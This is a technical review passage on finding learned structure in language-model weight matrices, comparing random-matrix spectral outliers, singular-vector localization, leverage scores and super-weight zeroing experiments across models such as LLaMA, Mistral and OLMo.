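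*Small Singular Values Matter* tested whether these components matter by dividing the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten groups by size, setting one group to zero in all matrices of one type, and measuring the increase in perplexity. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity greatly, but this alone is weak evidence because it also changes the matrix most. The result for small values is more convincing. In the MLP up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing groups from the middle, even though it changed the matrices less. The paper's final version, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, reports that removing values that deviate from the random-matrix prediction raises perplexity far more than removing values from the bulk.

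Small singular values became more important after fine-tuning. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values before fine-tuning it to answer yes/no questions, its accuracy hardly changed, but it fell sharply when they removed the smallest tenth after fine-tuning. They suggest that this explains why some earlier work found small singular values essential and other work found that removing them could improve a model.

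However, another of their experiments shows that removing a component can damage a model even if that component was not learned. They trained two small image classifiers, freezing the first two layers of one at their random initial values. The normal network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. They then removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers. The normal network stayed at about 50%, while the frozen one fell to random guessing. Its first two layers contained nothing learned, but the later layers had learned to depend on them. Removal experiments therefore show which components a model depends on, but identifying which ones it learned requires a comparison with the untrained matrix or the data.

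### Counting outliers in attention matrices

Dewage and colleagues counted spectral outliers in the attention matrices of 11 models, from BERT-base to LLaMA-3-8B. In LLaMA-2-7B, the query matrices have an average of 1,519 outliers among their 4,096 singular values, or 37%. These outliers account for 87.8% of the sum of the squared singular values. If the rest are noise, then noise makes up most of the components but only about an eighth of that sum.

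These numbers depend on where the threshold is, and it seems to be too low. The paper defines γ as the longer side of the matrix divided by the shorter side, and estimates the noise variance as median(s²)/(1 + γ), where s stands for the singular values. If it puts this estimate into the standard formula for the edge, a singular value counts as an outlier when

s² > median(s²) · (1 + √γ)² / (1 + γ).

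For a square matrix, γ is 1 and the right-hand side is twice the median. This puts the threshold at √2 ≈ 1.41 times the median singular value, but the true edge of a random square matrix is 2.48 times the median. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of pure noise, the threshold is therefore 73σ instead of 128σ. The singular values of a random square matrix follow a quarter-circle distribution, so 31% of them, or about 1,288, would exceed the threshold and count as outliers. These would account for 72% of the squared size.

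The same calculation for other shapes gives the noise columns below.

| Matrix | Shape | Outliers per layer, reported | Outliers in pure noise | Share of squared size, reported | Share in pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,519 | 1,288 | 87.8% | 72% |
| LLaMA-2-7B value | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,392 | 1,288 | 79.0% | 72% |
| LLaMA-3-8B attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,490 | 1,288 | 86.2% | 72% |
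| LLaMA-3-8B key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 341 | 138 | 75.4% | 25% |
| LLaMA-3-8B value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 219 | 138 | 43.1% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B value | 128 × 896 | 13 | 11 | 15.6% | 15% |

The paper probably used this threshold, since the match in the last row is nearly perfect. The match also means that, by this test, the value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B look almost exactly like noise. For a square matrix, the median-based estimate of the noise variance is only a third of the true value. The paper lists this estimate among its limitations but describes the error as slight.

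The trained matrices still differ from noise, especially LLaMA-3-8B's key matrices, but far fewer of their singular values are beyond what noise could produce than the outlier counts suggest. One of the paper's main patterns may also be mostly an effect of matrix shape. LLaMA-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, so the key and value matrices have fewer rows. The paper reports that value matrices have 6 to 27 times fewer outliers under this design and concludes that their learned structure is more diffuse. But noise would also produce 9 times fewer outliers in LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices than in its query matrices, compared with the reported 7 times fewer, and 25 times fewer in Qwen2.5-0.5B's, compared with the reported 27.

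Dewage and colleagues' threshold may also help explain their disagreement with Staats and colleagues, who found that the singular values of attention-output matrices mostly stay within the random bulk. Staats and colleagues set the noise level from the variance of all the entries in a matrix, which includes any learned structure and so raises the edge of the bulk too far. Dewage and colleagues' threshold is too low.

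Another table in the paper is labelled as a count of individual weights more than four standard deviations from zero, but it appears to repeat the singular-value counts, so it is not reliable evidence about individual weights. Its figure for the query matrices of LLaMA-2-7B is 48,599, which matches the average of 1,518.7 singular-value outliers per layer multiplied by 32 layers. Its figure for LLaMA-3-8B's query matrices is 49,133, but an experiment in the same paper zeroes 883,337 weights that exceed the same limit.

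### Removing outliers and bulk values

Dewage and colleagues also zeroed singular values and tested the models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. MMLU consists of exam questions, and PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25 on HellaSwag and MMLU and 0.5 on PIQA.

| Model and matrices | Singular values removed | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
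|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all attention | all 112,458 outliers | 0.814 → 0.256 | 0.627 → 0.269 | 0.823 → 0.508 |
| LLaMA-1-7B, all attention | 139,423 from the bulk | 0.761 → 0.754 | 0.352 → 0.292 | 0.793 → 0.791 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, all attention | 186,273 from the bulk | 0.760 → 0.710 | 0.458 → 0.329 | 0.790 → 0.752 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, attention output | 47,676 from the bulk | 0.821 → 0.789 | 0.660 → 0.606 | 0.812 → 0.797 |
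| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 7,013 from the bulk | 0.821 → 0.649 | 0.660 → 0.254 | 0.812 → 0.779 |

The contrast between the first two rows is the paper's main evidence that most of the learned structure is in the outliers. Removing the outliers reduces Mistral-7B to guessing, while removing even more singular values from the bulk lowers LLaMA-1-7B's HellaSwag score by only 0.7 points. But the rows are for different models. The paper doesn't report removing all the outliers from a LLaMA model, or bulk values from all the attention matrices of Mistral-7B.

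The comparison also matches the number of singular values removed but not their size. The outliers in Mistral-7B hold between 75% and 88% of the squared size of the query, key and attention-output matrices, while the bulk values removed from LLaMA-2-7B hold only about 7% to 11%. Removing the outliers would probably do more damage, whatever the origin of the components. If the threshold is as low as it seems, the Mistral experiment removed the top third of the singular values, many of which may lie inside the true bulk. The experiment shows that the model needs its larger components, but not that the damage comes from losing the ones too large to be explained by noise.

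The bulk matters more than one would conclude from HellaSwag alone. LLaMA-1-7B starts only 10 points above guessing on MMLU and loses 6 of them. The effect is even clearer in the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, where removing about 219 of the 1,024 singular values in each layer reduces MMLU to guessing. The experiment used one random selection, so repeating it with others would show how typical this result is.

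Staats and colleagues' findings may explain this result. In the key and value matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of LLaMA-3-8B, they found singular values below the lower edge of the bulk whose vectors overlap with the activations. Dewage and colleagues use only an upper threshold, so they would classify such values as bulk. If so, the result counts against treating small singular values as noise, but it fits the broader idea that singular values outside the bulk, whether above or below it, show what the model has learned.

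### What this implies about individual coordinates

On this view, learned structure is located in a set of singular components within a matrix, not in a set of coordinates. Rotating the residual stream, as *QuaRot* does, leaves the singular values unchanged. It also preserves the overlaps between singular vectors and activations, because both rotate together.

Singular values that look random don't rule out an important row or entry. Staats and colleagues interpret the attention-output matrices as close to their random initial state, yet Dewage and colleagues found that one row of these matrices is unusually long in 30 of LLaMA-3-8B's 32 layers. Neither paper claims that coordinates in such matrices are unimportant. Staats and colleagues report overlaps only for blocks 5, 10 and 15 of Llama and Pythia, whereas most known super weights are in earlier blocks.

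Martin and Mahoney expect that outlier vectors tend to be localized, which is the closest this view comes to a prediction about coordinates. If this held reliably in language models, one could search for super weights and rogue dimensions by computing the kurtosis of only the outlier vectors. The search would still miss any large weight that does not push a singular value out of the bulk.

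## The view that individual coordinates must be tested as well

The non-linear function in a transformer's MLP acts on each hidden unit separately, and the normalization step multiplies each residual-stream coordinate by its own learned factor. Training can therefore make a particular row or column important in a way that an arbitrary direction could not be. This is the main reason to test coordinates directly, using either the entries of the singular vectors or the rows, columns and entries of the weight matrix itself.

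Physics gives some reason to expect localized vectors. In a matrix that describes a disordered material, each coordinate stands for a site, and its diagonal entry is the site's energy. According to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026), an eigenvalue outside the bulk should have an eigenvector localized on the site with the unusually large energy. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) applies this idea to neural networks and argues that the heavy-tailed spectra studied by Martin and Mahoney are only a surface sign of localization. But weight matrices have no special diagonal, and a pattern spread over every entry can also produce an outlier, so measurements are needed to determine whether the vectors of trained networks are localized.

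### Singular vectors in image classifiers

Thamm and colleagues tested the entries of singular vectors in several image classifiers. They trained fully connected networks, with hidden layers of 512 or 1,024 units, and a small convolutional network called miniAlexNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The fully connected networks classified every training image correctly but only about 55% of new ones, compared with 78.5% for miniAlexNet. The researchers also downloaded AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, much larger networks trained on ImageNet.

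Thamm and colleagues also calculated the IPR of each singular vector, and averaged both the IPRs and the p-values of their Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests over 15 neighbouring singular values. In the 512-unit network, most vectors looked random, and the p-values fell only near the largest singular values. The 1,024-unit network and the first fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG19 gave the same result, and the IPR rose where the p-values fell. In miniAlexNet's second convolutional layer, vectors at both ends of the spectrum deviated from randomness, but Thamm and colleagues consider this result less reliable because the matrix has only 300 singular values.

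These results fit the view that singular values show where the learned structure is, because the unusual vectors mostly belong to the unusual singular values. They don't show that every localized vector belongs to an unusual singular value, because averaging over neighbouring vectors can hide a single localized one, in the IPRs as well as in the p-values. For random vectors of 512 entries, kurtosis has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so a kurtosis of 4 is 4.6 standard deviations above the expected value. If that vector is averaged with 14 random neighbours, the mean kurtosis is 3.07, which is only 1.2 standard deviations above what 15 random vectors would give. Only a much more localized vector would be noticeable in the average. For example, a vector with a single non-zero entry would raise the average IPR to about 12 times the random value.

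Thamm and colleagues also tested only the singular vectors on the shorter side of each matrix. For LLaMA-2-7B's 4,096 × 11,008 down-projection, those would be the left vectors, which could reveal a super weight's row but not its column. Finding the exact cell also requires the right vectors or the raw row.

Image classifiers are also a poor guide to rogue dimensions. The networks in this study have no residual stream, so coordinate 300 in one layer has no particular connection to coordinate 300 in the next. A language model reuses the same coordinates in every block, so large values at one coordinate can affect the whole network.

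### Lazy and rich training

Thamm and colleagues then varied how far the weights moved during training. They multiplied the network's outputs by a factor α before converting them to class probabilities, and divided the loss by α². When α is large, small changes to the weights are enough to change the predictions, so the weights stay close to their random starting values. This is called lazy training, and its opposite is rich training. The results for the second layer of the 512-unit network were:

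| Training | α | Accuracy on new images | Singular vectors that deviate from random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.5 | 52.7% | those with the largest and smallest singular values |
| Typical | 1 | 55.2% | those with the largest singular values |
| Lazy | 5 | 50.4% | none |

The lazy network shows that a matrix can pass every test of randomness and still contain something learned. When Thamm and colleagues reset its second layer to the initial weights, accuracy fell from 50.4% to 42.3%. The learned change was too small to stand out against the random weights it was added to. In the matrix left after subtracting the initial weights, the vectors with the largest singular values did deviate from the Gaussian.

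The same subtraction would be possible for a language model whose developers publish its initial weights, such as Pythia. Staats and colleagues already used Pythia's untrained checkpoint for comparison. For most other models, only the final weights are available, so a random-looking vector is weak evidence that training did not change that part of the matrix.

### Kurtosis of language-model weights

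No one seems to have published the IPR of the singular vectors of language-model weights. The closest work applies concentration measures to other quantities. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) computes the IPR of singular vectors of attention logits, the raw scores that determine how strongly each token draws on the others. Each entry of such a vector corresponds to a position in the text, not to a coordinate of the model. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) converts a neuron's weights into one score per vocabulary token and takes the kurtosis of those scores. A high value means the neuron acts strongly on only a few tokens. Rotating the residual stream leaves the scores unchanged, so they cannot be used to tell whether a neuron's weights are concentrated on a few coordinates.

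Several groups have examined the raw weights, with apparently conflicting results. Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) plots histograms of GPT-2's weights and describes them as nearly Gaussian, without outliers except in the LayerNorm parameters. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) reports average kurtosis near 3 for several large models, though its analysis includes a filtering step. If the filter removes extreme weights, it removes the values that affect kurtosis most. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) likewise states that the spectra of trained weight matrices are heavy-tailed but their individual entries are not. By contrast, *Neural Weight Compression for Language Models* (2025) finds kurtosis above the Gaussian value in most of Llama 3-8B's matrices, and extremely high kurtosis in the query, key and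 attention-output matrices of the first block.

A matrix can be nearly Gaussian overall and still contain a super weight. Suppose LLaMA-2-7B's down-projection were Gaussian with standard deviation σ, except for one weight of 50σ. The matrix has 45 million entries, so this weight would raise the overall kurtosis by only 50⁴/45,000,000 ≈ 0.14 and would be invisible in a histogram. But the kurtosis would be about 380 in the weight's row, which has 11,008 entries, and about 590 in its column, which has 4,096. A search for single weights should therefore score each row and column separately rather than the whole matrix.

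### Long rows and columns that recur across layers

Dewage and colleagues calculate the Euclidean norm of every row or column of an attention matrix that corresponds to a residual-stream coordinate. These are the columns of the query, key and value matrices and the rows of the attention output matrix. The researchers flag a coordinate if its norm is more than four standard deviations above the mean for that matrix, and call it persistent if they flag it in at least three layers. The table lists some of the most persistent coordinates and the number of layers in which each was flagged.

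| Model | Coordinate | Query | Key | Value | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (32 layers) | 2533 | 32 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| | 3431 | 25 | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| | 1512 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| LLaMA-3-8B (32 layers) | 2977 | 24 | 22 | 0 | 8 |
| | 4055 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| BERT-base (12 layers) | 381 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| | 308 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Chance cannot explain why coordinate 2533 was flagged in all 32 query matrices. In a Gaussian matrix, a norm exceeds the limit with probability about 3 in 100,000, so 32 such matrices would produce about four flags in total. The chance that any of the 4,096 coordinates would be flagged three times is below one in a million.

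Coordinate 2533 is also one of LLaMA-2-7B's two massive-activation coordinates and the row of its super weight. Dewage and colleagues found it without running text through the model or examining a down-projection. But they found 54 persistent coordinates in LLaMA-2-7B, while Sun and colleagues identified only 12 with massive activations or smaller outliers, so at least 42 of the 54 must have neither. Some of these may have a function that activation size doesn't reveal. Coordinate 1512, for example, has an unusually long row in the attention-output matrix of every layer but is not one of the two massive-activation coordinates.

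The columns of the query, key and value matrices need a further check, because the normalization step multiplies the residual stream by learned factors just before these matrices are applied. A small factor followed by a long column can have the same effect as an ordinary factor followed by an ordinary column. Dewage and colleagues don't mention folding these factors into the matrices, which *QuaRot* does, so some long columns may only compensate for small factors. This doesn't affect the rows of the attention-output matrix, whose output is added directly to the stream.

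### Zeroing the largest entries

Dewage and colleagues mapped the individual entries more than four standard deviations from zero and found that they form bands. They interpret the bands in the query matrices as particular attention heads and those in the attention-output matrices as preferred output coordinates. But they describe the attention-output bands as columns, while in the layout they use for their norms, output coordinates are rows. The maps may be transposed, or these bands may also correspond to attention heads.

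To test whether the large entries matter, the researchers set them to zero in LLaMA-3-8B, one type of matrix at a time. The unmodified model scored 66.0% on MMLU.

| Matrices | Entries zeroed | Share of entries | Multiple of the Gaussian number | Drop in MMLU | Drop per 100,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 234,239 | 0.17% | 28 | 21.8 points | 9.3 |
| Query | 883,337 | 0.16% | 26 | 17.2 points | 1.9 |
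| Value | 98,866 | 0.07% | 12 | 4.8 points | 4.9 |

The fourth column, calculated from the number of entries in each matrix, shows that these matrices have far more large entries than Gaussian matrices would. This is evidence against the claim that the entries of trained weight matrices are never heavy-tailed.

Dewage and colleagues conclude that the large entries matter most in the key matrices and least in the value matrices. The total drops support this ranking, but the team zeroed about nine times as many query entries as value entries, and zeroing the value entries did more damage per entry. This comparison is rough, because damage may not grow in proportion to the number of entries removed.

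The bigger problem is that the experiment has no control that zeroes the same number of randomly chosen entries. Without one, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from removing unusually large weights and how much from removing any weights at all. The experiment also needs a second control that zeroes random entries whose squares add up to the same total. Each entry it zeroed exceeds 4σ, so its square is at least 16 times the average square. The zeroed query entries are 0.16% of all query entries but account for at least 2.6% of the sum of squares.

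Dewage and colleagues recommend shuffled and randomly initialized matrices as controls for the spatial patterns. Neither control would show whether an entry's position matters, as the coordinate view centrally claims. To test this, one could zero large entries inside persistent rows and columns and compare the damage with that from zeroing equally large entries elsewhere.

### Weight outliers in down-projections

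Dewage and colleagues test only attention matrices, but *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also examines MLP matrices. It defines a weight outlier as an entry more than 1,000 times the mean absolute value of its row. This threshold is very strict, since the largest entry in a Gaussian row of 11,008 is only about five times the mean absolute value. To qualify, a single entry in such a row would have to be about 880σ, and it would account for nearly 99% of the row's squared length.

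However, they locate the outliers by dividing the largest value in each column by the column's mean. This ratio is close to the max-to-median ratio of the column's entries. It may not select the same weights as the definition, because a weight can be extreme for its column but not for its row. In LLaMA-2-7B, the ratio is highest in the down-projections of the second layer and the last two layers.

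Apple's *The Super Weight* places the model's super weight in the second layer (block 1, counting from zero). According to An and colleagues, outlier weights in this layer's gate and up-projection first produce extreme values at a few hidden units. The down-projection then amplifies these values and writes them to coordinates 1415 and 2533, the two massive-activation coordinates. In the final layers, values of the opposite sign gradually cancel the large activations, which may be why the last two down-projections also contain outliers. Apple lists no super weight in those layers, so an extreme column ratio is not sufficient evidence of one.

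The pattern also depends on the architecture. An and colleagues found similar outliers in Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B and several other models, and fine-tuning hardly changed them. In OPT-6.7B, whose MLP has no gate and uses a different activation function, the outliers were more dispersed. A search for one dominant entry could therefore work well on Llama models and poorly on OPT.

In a further experiment, they trained five versions of GPT-2 with different attention mechanisms. The usual version and two versions with an added bias developed activation outliers. The two versions in which attention could scale its output according to the context did not. Rounding the weights to 8 bits raised the perplexity of one of these two from 26.95 to 29.22, and that of the usual version from 27.24 to 93.44. Both models performed about equally well before rounding, so not every language model needs large activations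 at fixed coordinates. Whether training produces them depends on the architecture.

### Incoherence

Individual coordinates matter to engineers who compress models because one large weight can make the rounding of all the others coarser. Storing each weight in 4 bits allows 16 levels. If the levels are evenly spaced and the largest weight is 50σ, they must run from −50σ to 50σ and lie 6.7σ apart. The two closest to zero are at ±3.3σ, so almost every weight is rounded to one of these two values. In a Gaussian matrix the size of LLaMA-2-7B's down-projection, the largest weight is about 5.7σ, so the levels are only 0.76σ apart. Practical methods often use separate levels for small groups of weights, so that a large weight makes the rounding coarser only within its own group.

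QuIP, a compression method that Chee, Cai and colleagues published in 2023, deals with this by lowering the weight incoherence μ, the ratio of largest entry to root mean square that *OptRot* also reduces. QuIP similarly requires that no entry in the eigenvectors of a second matrix exceed μ/√n. This matrix describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and therefore how much each rounding error affects the output.

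This condition limits how localized a vector can be. If no entry of a unit vector exceeds μ/√n, then

Σvᵢ⁴ ≤ (μ²/n) · Σvᵢ² = μ²/n,

so its kurtosis is at most μ². Incoherence is thus a guarantee against localization, while IPR and kurtosis measure how much localization there is. A typical random vector with 4,096 entries has μ ≈ 3.8, and a vector with a single non-zero entry has μ = 64.

QuIP makes the weight matrix incoherent by multiplying it on both sides by random rotations before rounding, and reverses the rotations afterwards. The rotations leave every singular value unchanged, so the benefit must come from changing how the matrix is oriented relative to the coordinate axes. This is good evidence that coordinates affect how well a matrix can be compressed, but showing that large entries matter to the model's predictions requires removal experiments.

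### When singular values nearly coincide

One objection to scoring individual singular vectors is that they are not unique when two singular values are exactly equal. If both values are s, the two components sum to s(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ). Rotating u₁ and u₂ within the plane they span, and v₁ and v₂ within theirs by the same angle, leaves this sum unchanged. The rotated vectors give an equally valid decomposition but can have quite different IPRs, so each vector's IPR depends on which decomposition the software returns.

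Trained matrices rarely have exactly equal singular values, but nearly equal ones cause almost the same problem, because a small change to the weights can rotate their singular vectors a long way. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of noise with standard deviation σ, the singular values lie between 0 and 128σ, so the average gap is only about 0.03σ. If every weight changes randomly by about 3% of σ, two neighbouring singular vectors typically rotate into each other by about 25 degrees. Rounding weights to 4 bits usually changes them by more than 3% of σ.

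The objection probably applies to trained networks too. Thamm and colleagues found that the gaps between neighbouring singular values still followed the random-matrix prediction after training, even in AlexNet and VGG19. Under this prediction, called the Wigner surmise, about 0.8% of gaps are less than a tenth of the average, or about 32 among 4,096 singular values.

Vectors with singular values far above the bulk are much less likely to mix with others, because a wide gap separates them from the rest. The objection therefore does little to weaken Thamm and colleagues' finding that the vectors with the largest singular values deviate from random. It is a bigger problem for their finding that bulk vectors look random, since a localized vector that mixes with enough neighbours will also look random.

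### Leverage scores

The remedy is to score the whole subspace that a group of vectors spans. If u₁, …, u_k are the vectors in the group, the leverage score of coordinate i is

ℓᵢ = (u₁)ᵢ² + (u₂)ᵢ² + … + (u_k)ᵢ².

The leverage score of coordinate i is the squared length of row i in the matrix whose columns are the k vectors. Rotating the vectors among themselves multiplies that row by a rotation, which preserves its length, so the score is the same for every orthonormal basis of the subspace. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the scores of all n coordinates add up to k.

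If a = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and b = (0, ½, ½, ½, ½) are singular vectors with the same singular value, rotating them by 45 degrees gives (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Both have a first entry of 0.71, and the other entries are all 0.35 in the first vector and −0.35 in the second.

| Choice of vectors | IPR of first vector | IPR of second vector | Leverage of coordinate 1 | Leverage of each other coordinate |
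|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.25 |

After the rotation, neither IPR reveals that one coordinate is special, but its leverage score is still 1.

Leverage scores become more useful as the group grows. If a vector with a single non-zero entry mixes evenly with 99 random vectors of 4,096 entries, each of the resulting 100 vectors has a kurtosis of about 3.35. This is just below the 3.39 needed for significance in a search of 8,192 vectors, so the search would probably find nothing conclusive. The coordinate of the non-zero entry, however, has a leverage score of 1. Leverage scores in a random subspace of the same size average 0.024 with a standard deviation of 0.0034, which puts that coordinate nearly 300 standard deviations above the average.

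If every coordinate has a low leverage score, the subspace contains no localized vector, because the squared entry of any unit vector in the subspace is at most the leverage score of that coordinate. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* uses a related argument. The singular vectors of the attention logits lie almost entirely in the space that the keys span, so incoherent keys limit how localized those vectors can be. The incoherence parameter of the keys stays near 1.5 in all 16 models tested, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. This rules out strong localization on individual tokens, but not on individual coordinates of the weights.

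All components above the bulk edge are a natural choice of group, but the result then depends on how that edge is calibrated. If the threshold is too low, the group includes random vectors, each of which adds about 1/n to every score and so reduces the contrast between coordinates. In the extreme case, the group contains all 4,096 left singular vectors of a square matrix, and every coordinate has a leverage score of exactly 1.

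Weighting each vector by its squared singular value avoids the choice:

s₁²(u₁)ᵢ² + s₂²(u₂)ᵢ² + … = squared length of row i of W.

The row norms that Dewage and colleagues use are thus a weighted form of leverage score, and near-ties between singular values cannot affect them. Near-ties also cannot affect column norms, or the kurtosis and max-to-median ratio of raw rows and columns, because none of these requires a decomposition. But the weighting makes strong components dominate the norm, so a coordinate that stands out only in weak components can have an ordinary row norm. Finding it still requires leverage scores for a group of those components.

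## The view that weights must be read together with activations

A weight affects a model's output only by multiplying an activation. A moderate weight can therefore matter a lot if its activation is huge, while even the largest weight in the model has almost no effect if its activation is always close to zero. On this view, no statistic of the weights alone, such as size or kurtosis, can identify the weights that matter. Yu and colleagues found super weights by recording activations, and the main evidence against weight statistics comes from comparisons with their method.

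### Why the input matters

Output j of a down-projection is yⱼ = Wⱼ₁h₁ + Wⱼ₂h₂ + …, where hₖ is the value of hidden unit k. Suppose a row has 11,008 weights with a typical size of 0.02, and most hidden units have values of about 0.1 but one has a value of 500. The table compares what different weights in this row would contribute to yⱼ.

| | Weight | Hidden unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
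| Large weight on the extreme unit | 0.6 | 500 | 300 |
| Moderate weight on the extreme unit | 0.06 | 500 | 30 |
| Very large weight on an ordinary unit | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| All the other weights together | about 0.02 each | about 0.1 each | about 0.2 |

The weight of 1.2 is 20 times as large as the moderate weight of 0.06 but contributes 1/250 as much. A Gaussian row would have about 30 weights at least as large as 0.06, so the moderate weight's importance can't be inferred from its size.

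Hidden units do reach such values. Llama's MLP computes each one as a product, hₖ = SiLU(gₖ·x)(uₖ·x), where gₖ and uₖ are rows of the gate and up-projections, and SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, studied the few tokens that develop massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B. For these tokens, SiLU changes very little, and at the hidden units responsible, gₖ and uₖ point in nearly the same direction. The unit's value therefore grows with the square of the input's component along that direction. If both factors are 25, for example, the value is 625.

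*House of Cards* (2024) used hidden-unit values to select whole groups of weights. Zeroing the weights that contribute to the largest hidden units of an early MLP completely disrupted the models. Zeroing all the other weights (evidently only those in that MLP) removed far more weights but did comparatively little harm.

Another argument for this view is that weights can be rescaled without changing the model's output. If we multiply row k of the up-projection by 100 and divide column k of the down-projection by 100, the hidden unit becomes 100 times larger and its outgoing weights 100 times smaller, so the MLP gives the same output for every input. A super weight of 0.6 becomes 0.006, well below the typical 0.02, yet zeroing it does exactly as much damage as before. A weight's importance therefore cannot be determined from its size, or from its size relative to its row. Some compression methods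 rescale models in this way. Yu and colleagues found that one of them, AWQ, scales up the super weight of Llama-7B by a factor of 12.

Dividing a column by 100 doesn't change its kurtosis, max-to-median ratio or Hoyer sparsity, so the argument leaves open whether these measures could reveal the weight.

### Finding a super weight in one forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of the model on a text. The search by Yu and colleagues works as follows:

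1. Run the model on one prompt and record the largest absolute input and output of every down-projection.
2. Look for a block in which both the input and the output have an extreme spike.
3. Take the position of the input spike as the column of the super weight, and the position of the output spike as its row.
4. Set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the extreme activations have mostly disappeared.

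In Llama-7B, the input spike appears only in block 2, at hidden unit 7003, and the output of the same block spikes at coordinate 3968, which gives the weight at [3968, 7003]. The reasoning is that if hₖ and Wⱼₖ are both far larger than the other values, their product accounts for nearly all of yⱼ. Yu and colleagues call the search data-free because it works with any single prompt. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) describes the rule in Apple's code, which treats a cell as a candidate if both spikes exceed 50.

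The search can find only weights that stand out in their column. Every output receives the same hₖ, so output j stands out from the others only if Wⱼₖ stands out from the rest of column k. In the example above, typical weights of 0.02 on the extreme unit would contribute 10 to each of the other outputs. The large weight's 300 is a clear spike against this background, but the moderate weight's 30 is not. Activations are therefore needed mainly to find the column. Once the column is known, one can find the row by looking up the column's largest entry in the model file.

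Most of the rows in Apple's index have appeared above. These entries add the columns:

| Model | Block | Super weights [row, column] |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-13B | 2 | [2231, 2278], [2231, 6939] |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | [2070, 7310] |
| OLMo-1B | 1 | [1764, 1710], [1764, 8041] |
| Phi-3-mini | 2 | [525, 808], [1113, 808], [1693, 808] |
| Phi-3-mini | 4 | [525, 2723], [1113, 2723], [1693, 2723] |

In Phi-3-mini, one hidden unit in each of two blocks writes to the same three coordinates, so the index contains shared columns as well as shared rows. Yu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B into chat versions did not change the positions of their super weights.

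### Comparing one weight with 7,000 larger ones

Yu and colleagues then zeroed Llama-7B's super weight and, separately, its other 7,000 largest weights. C4 is a collection of web text. The last column is an average over seven benchmarks.

| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.1% |
| Zero the super weight | 1,211 | 764 | 35.1% |
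| Zero the other 7,000 largest weights | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.2% |
| Zero the super weight, restore the massive activation | 721 | 476 | 50.1% |

Some of the 7,000 weights are larger than the super weight, so this is strong evidence that size alone does not determine importance. But the phrase "the other 7,000 largest" suggests that the super weight is in the same group, which would place it among the largest 0.0001% of the model's 6.7 billion weights. Size would then help narrow the search considerably, even though it could not identify the super weight by itself.

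The last row shows the results of testing whether the super weight matters only because it creates the massive activation. Zeroing the super weight reduced this activation by 75%. Yu and colleagues then restored the activation's original value where it first appears and estimate that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The estimate is doubtful because two of the seven benchmark scores in that row match the original model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Perplexity doesn't depend on those scores, and it stayed above 450 on both WikiText-2 and C4, so the super weight must also act in other ways. Yu and colleagues point out that it affects the same output coordinate at every token, not just at those with massive activations.

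Removing super weights also makes common words such as "the" much more likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81.4% probability. Without its super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

### Zeroing the largest weights in other models

A search on a single prompt could pick up something peculiar to that prompt. Subramanian and colleagues checked for this by running OLMo-1B on 1,000 samples from WikiText-2 and recording which weights produced the largest spikes. They found 58 positions, nine of which appeared in all 1,000 samples. The next most frequent appeared in only 63%, so the nine form a distinct group.

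However, a weight can reliably produce a spike without being a super weight. The nine positions span layers 1 to 12, while Apple's index lists only two super weights for OLMo-1B, both in block 1. Subramanian and colleagues report zeroing only two weights in this model, so the importance of most of the nine is unknown.

They then compared published coordinates with a ranking of weights by size. They zeroed the weights at coordinates they attribute to Yu and colleagues in the first five models, and the two largest down-projection weights in the other five.

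| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 published | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 published | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 published | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 published | 8.08 | infinite |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 published | 7.44 | infinite |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 largest | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 largest | 9.51 | 9.51 |
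| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 largest | 11.96 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 largest | 12.21 | 12.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 largest | 24.08 | 24.04 |

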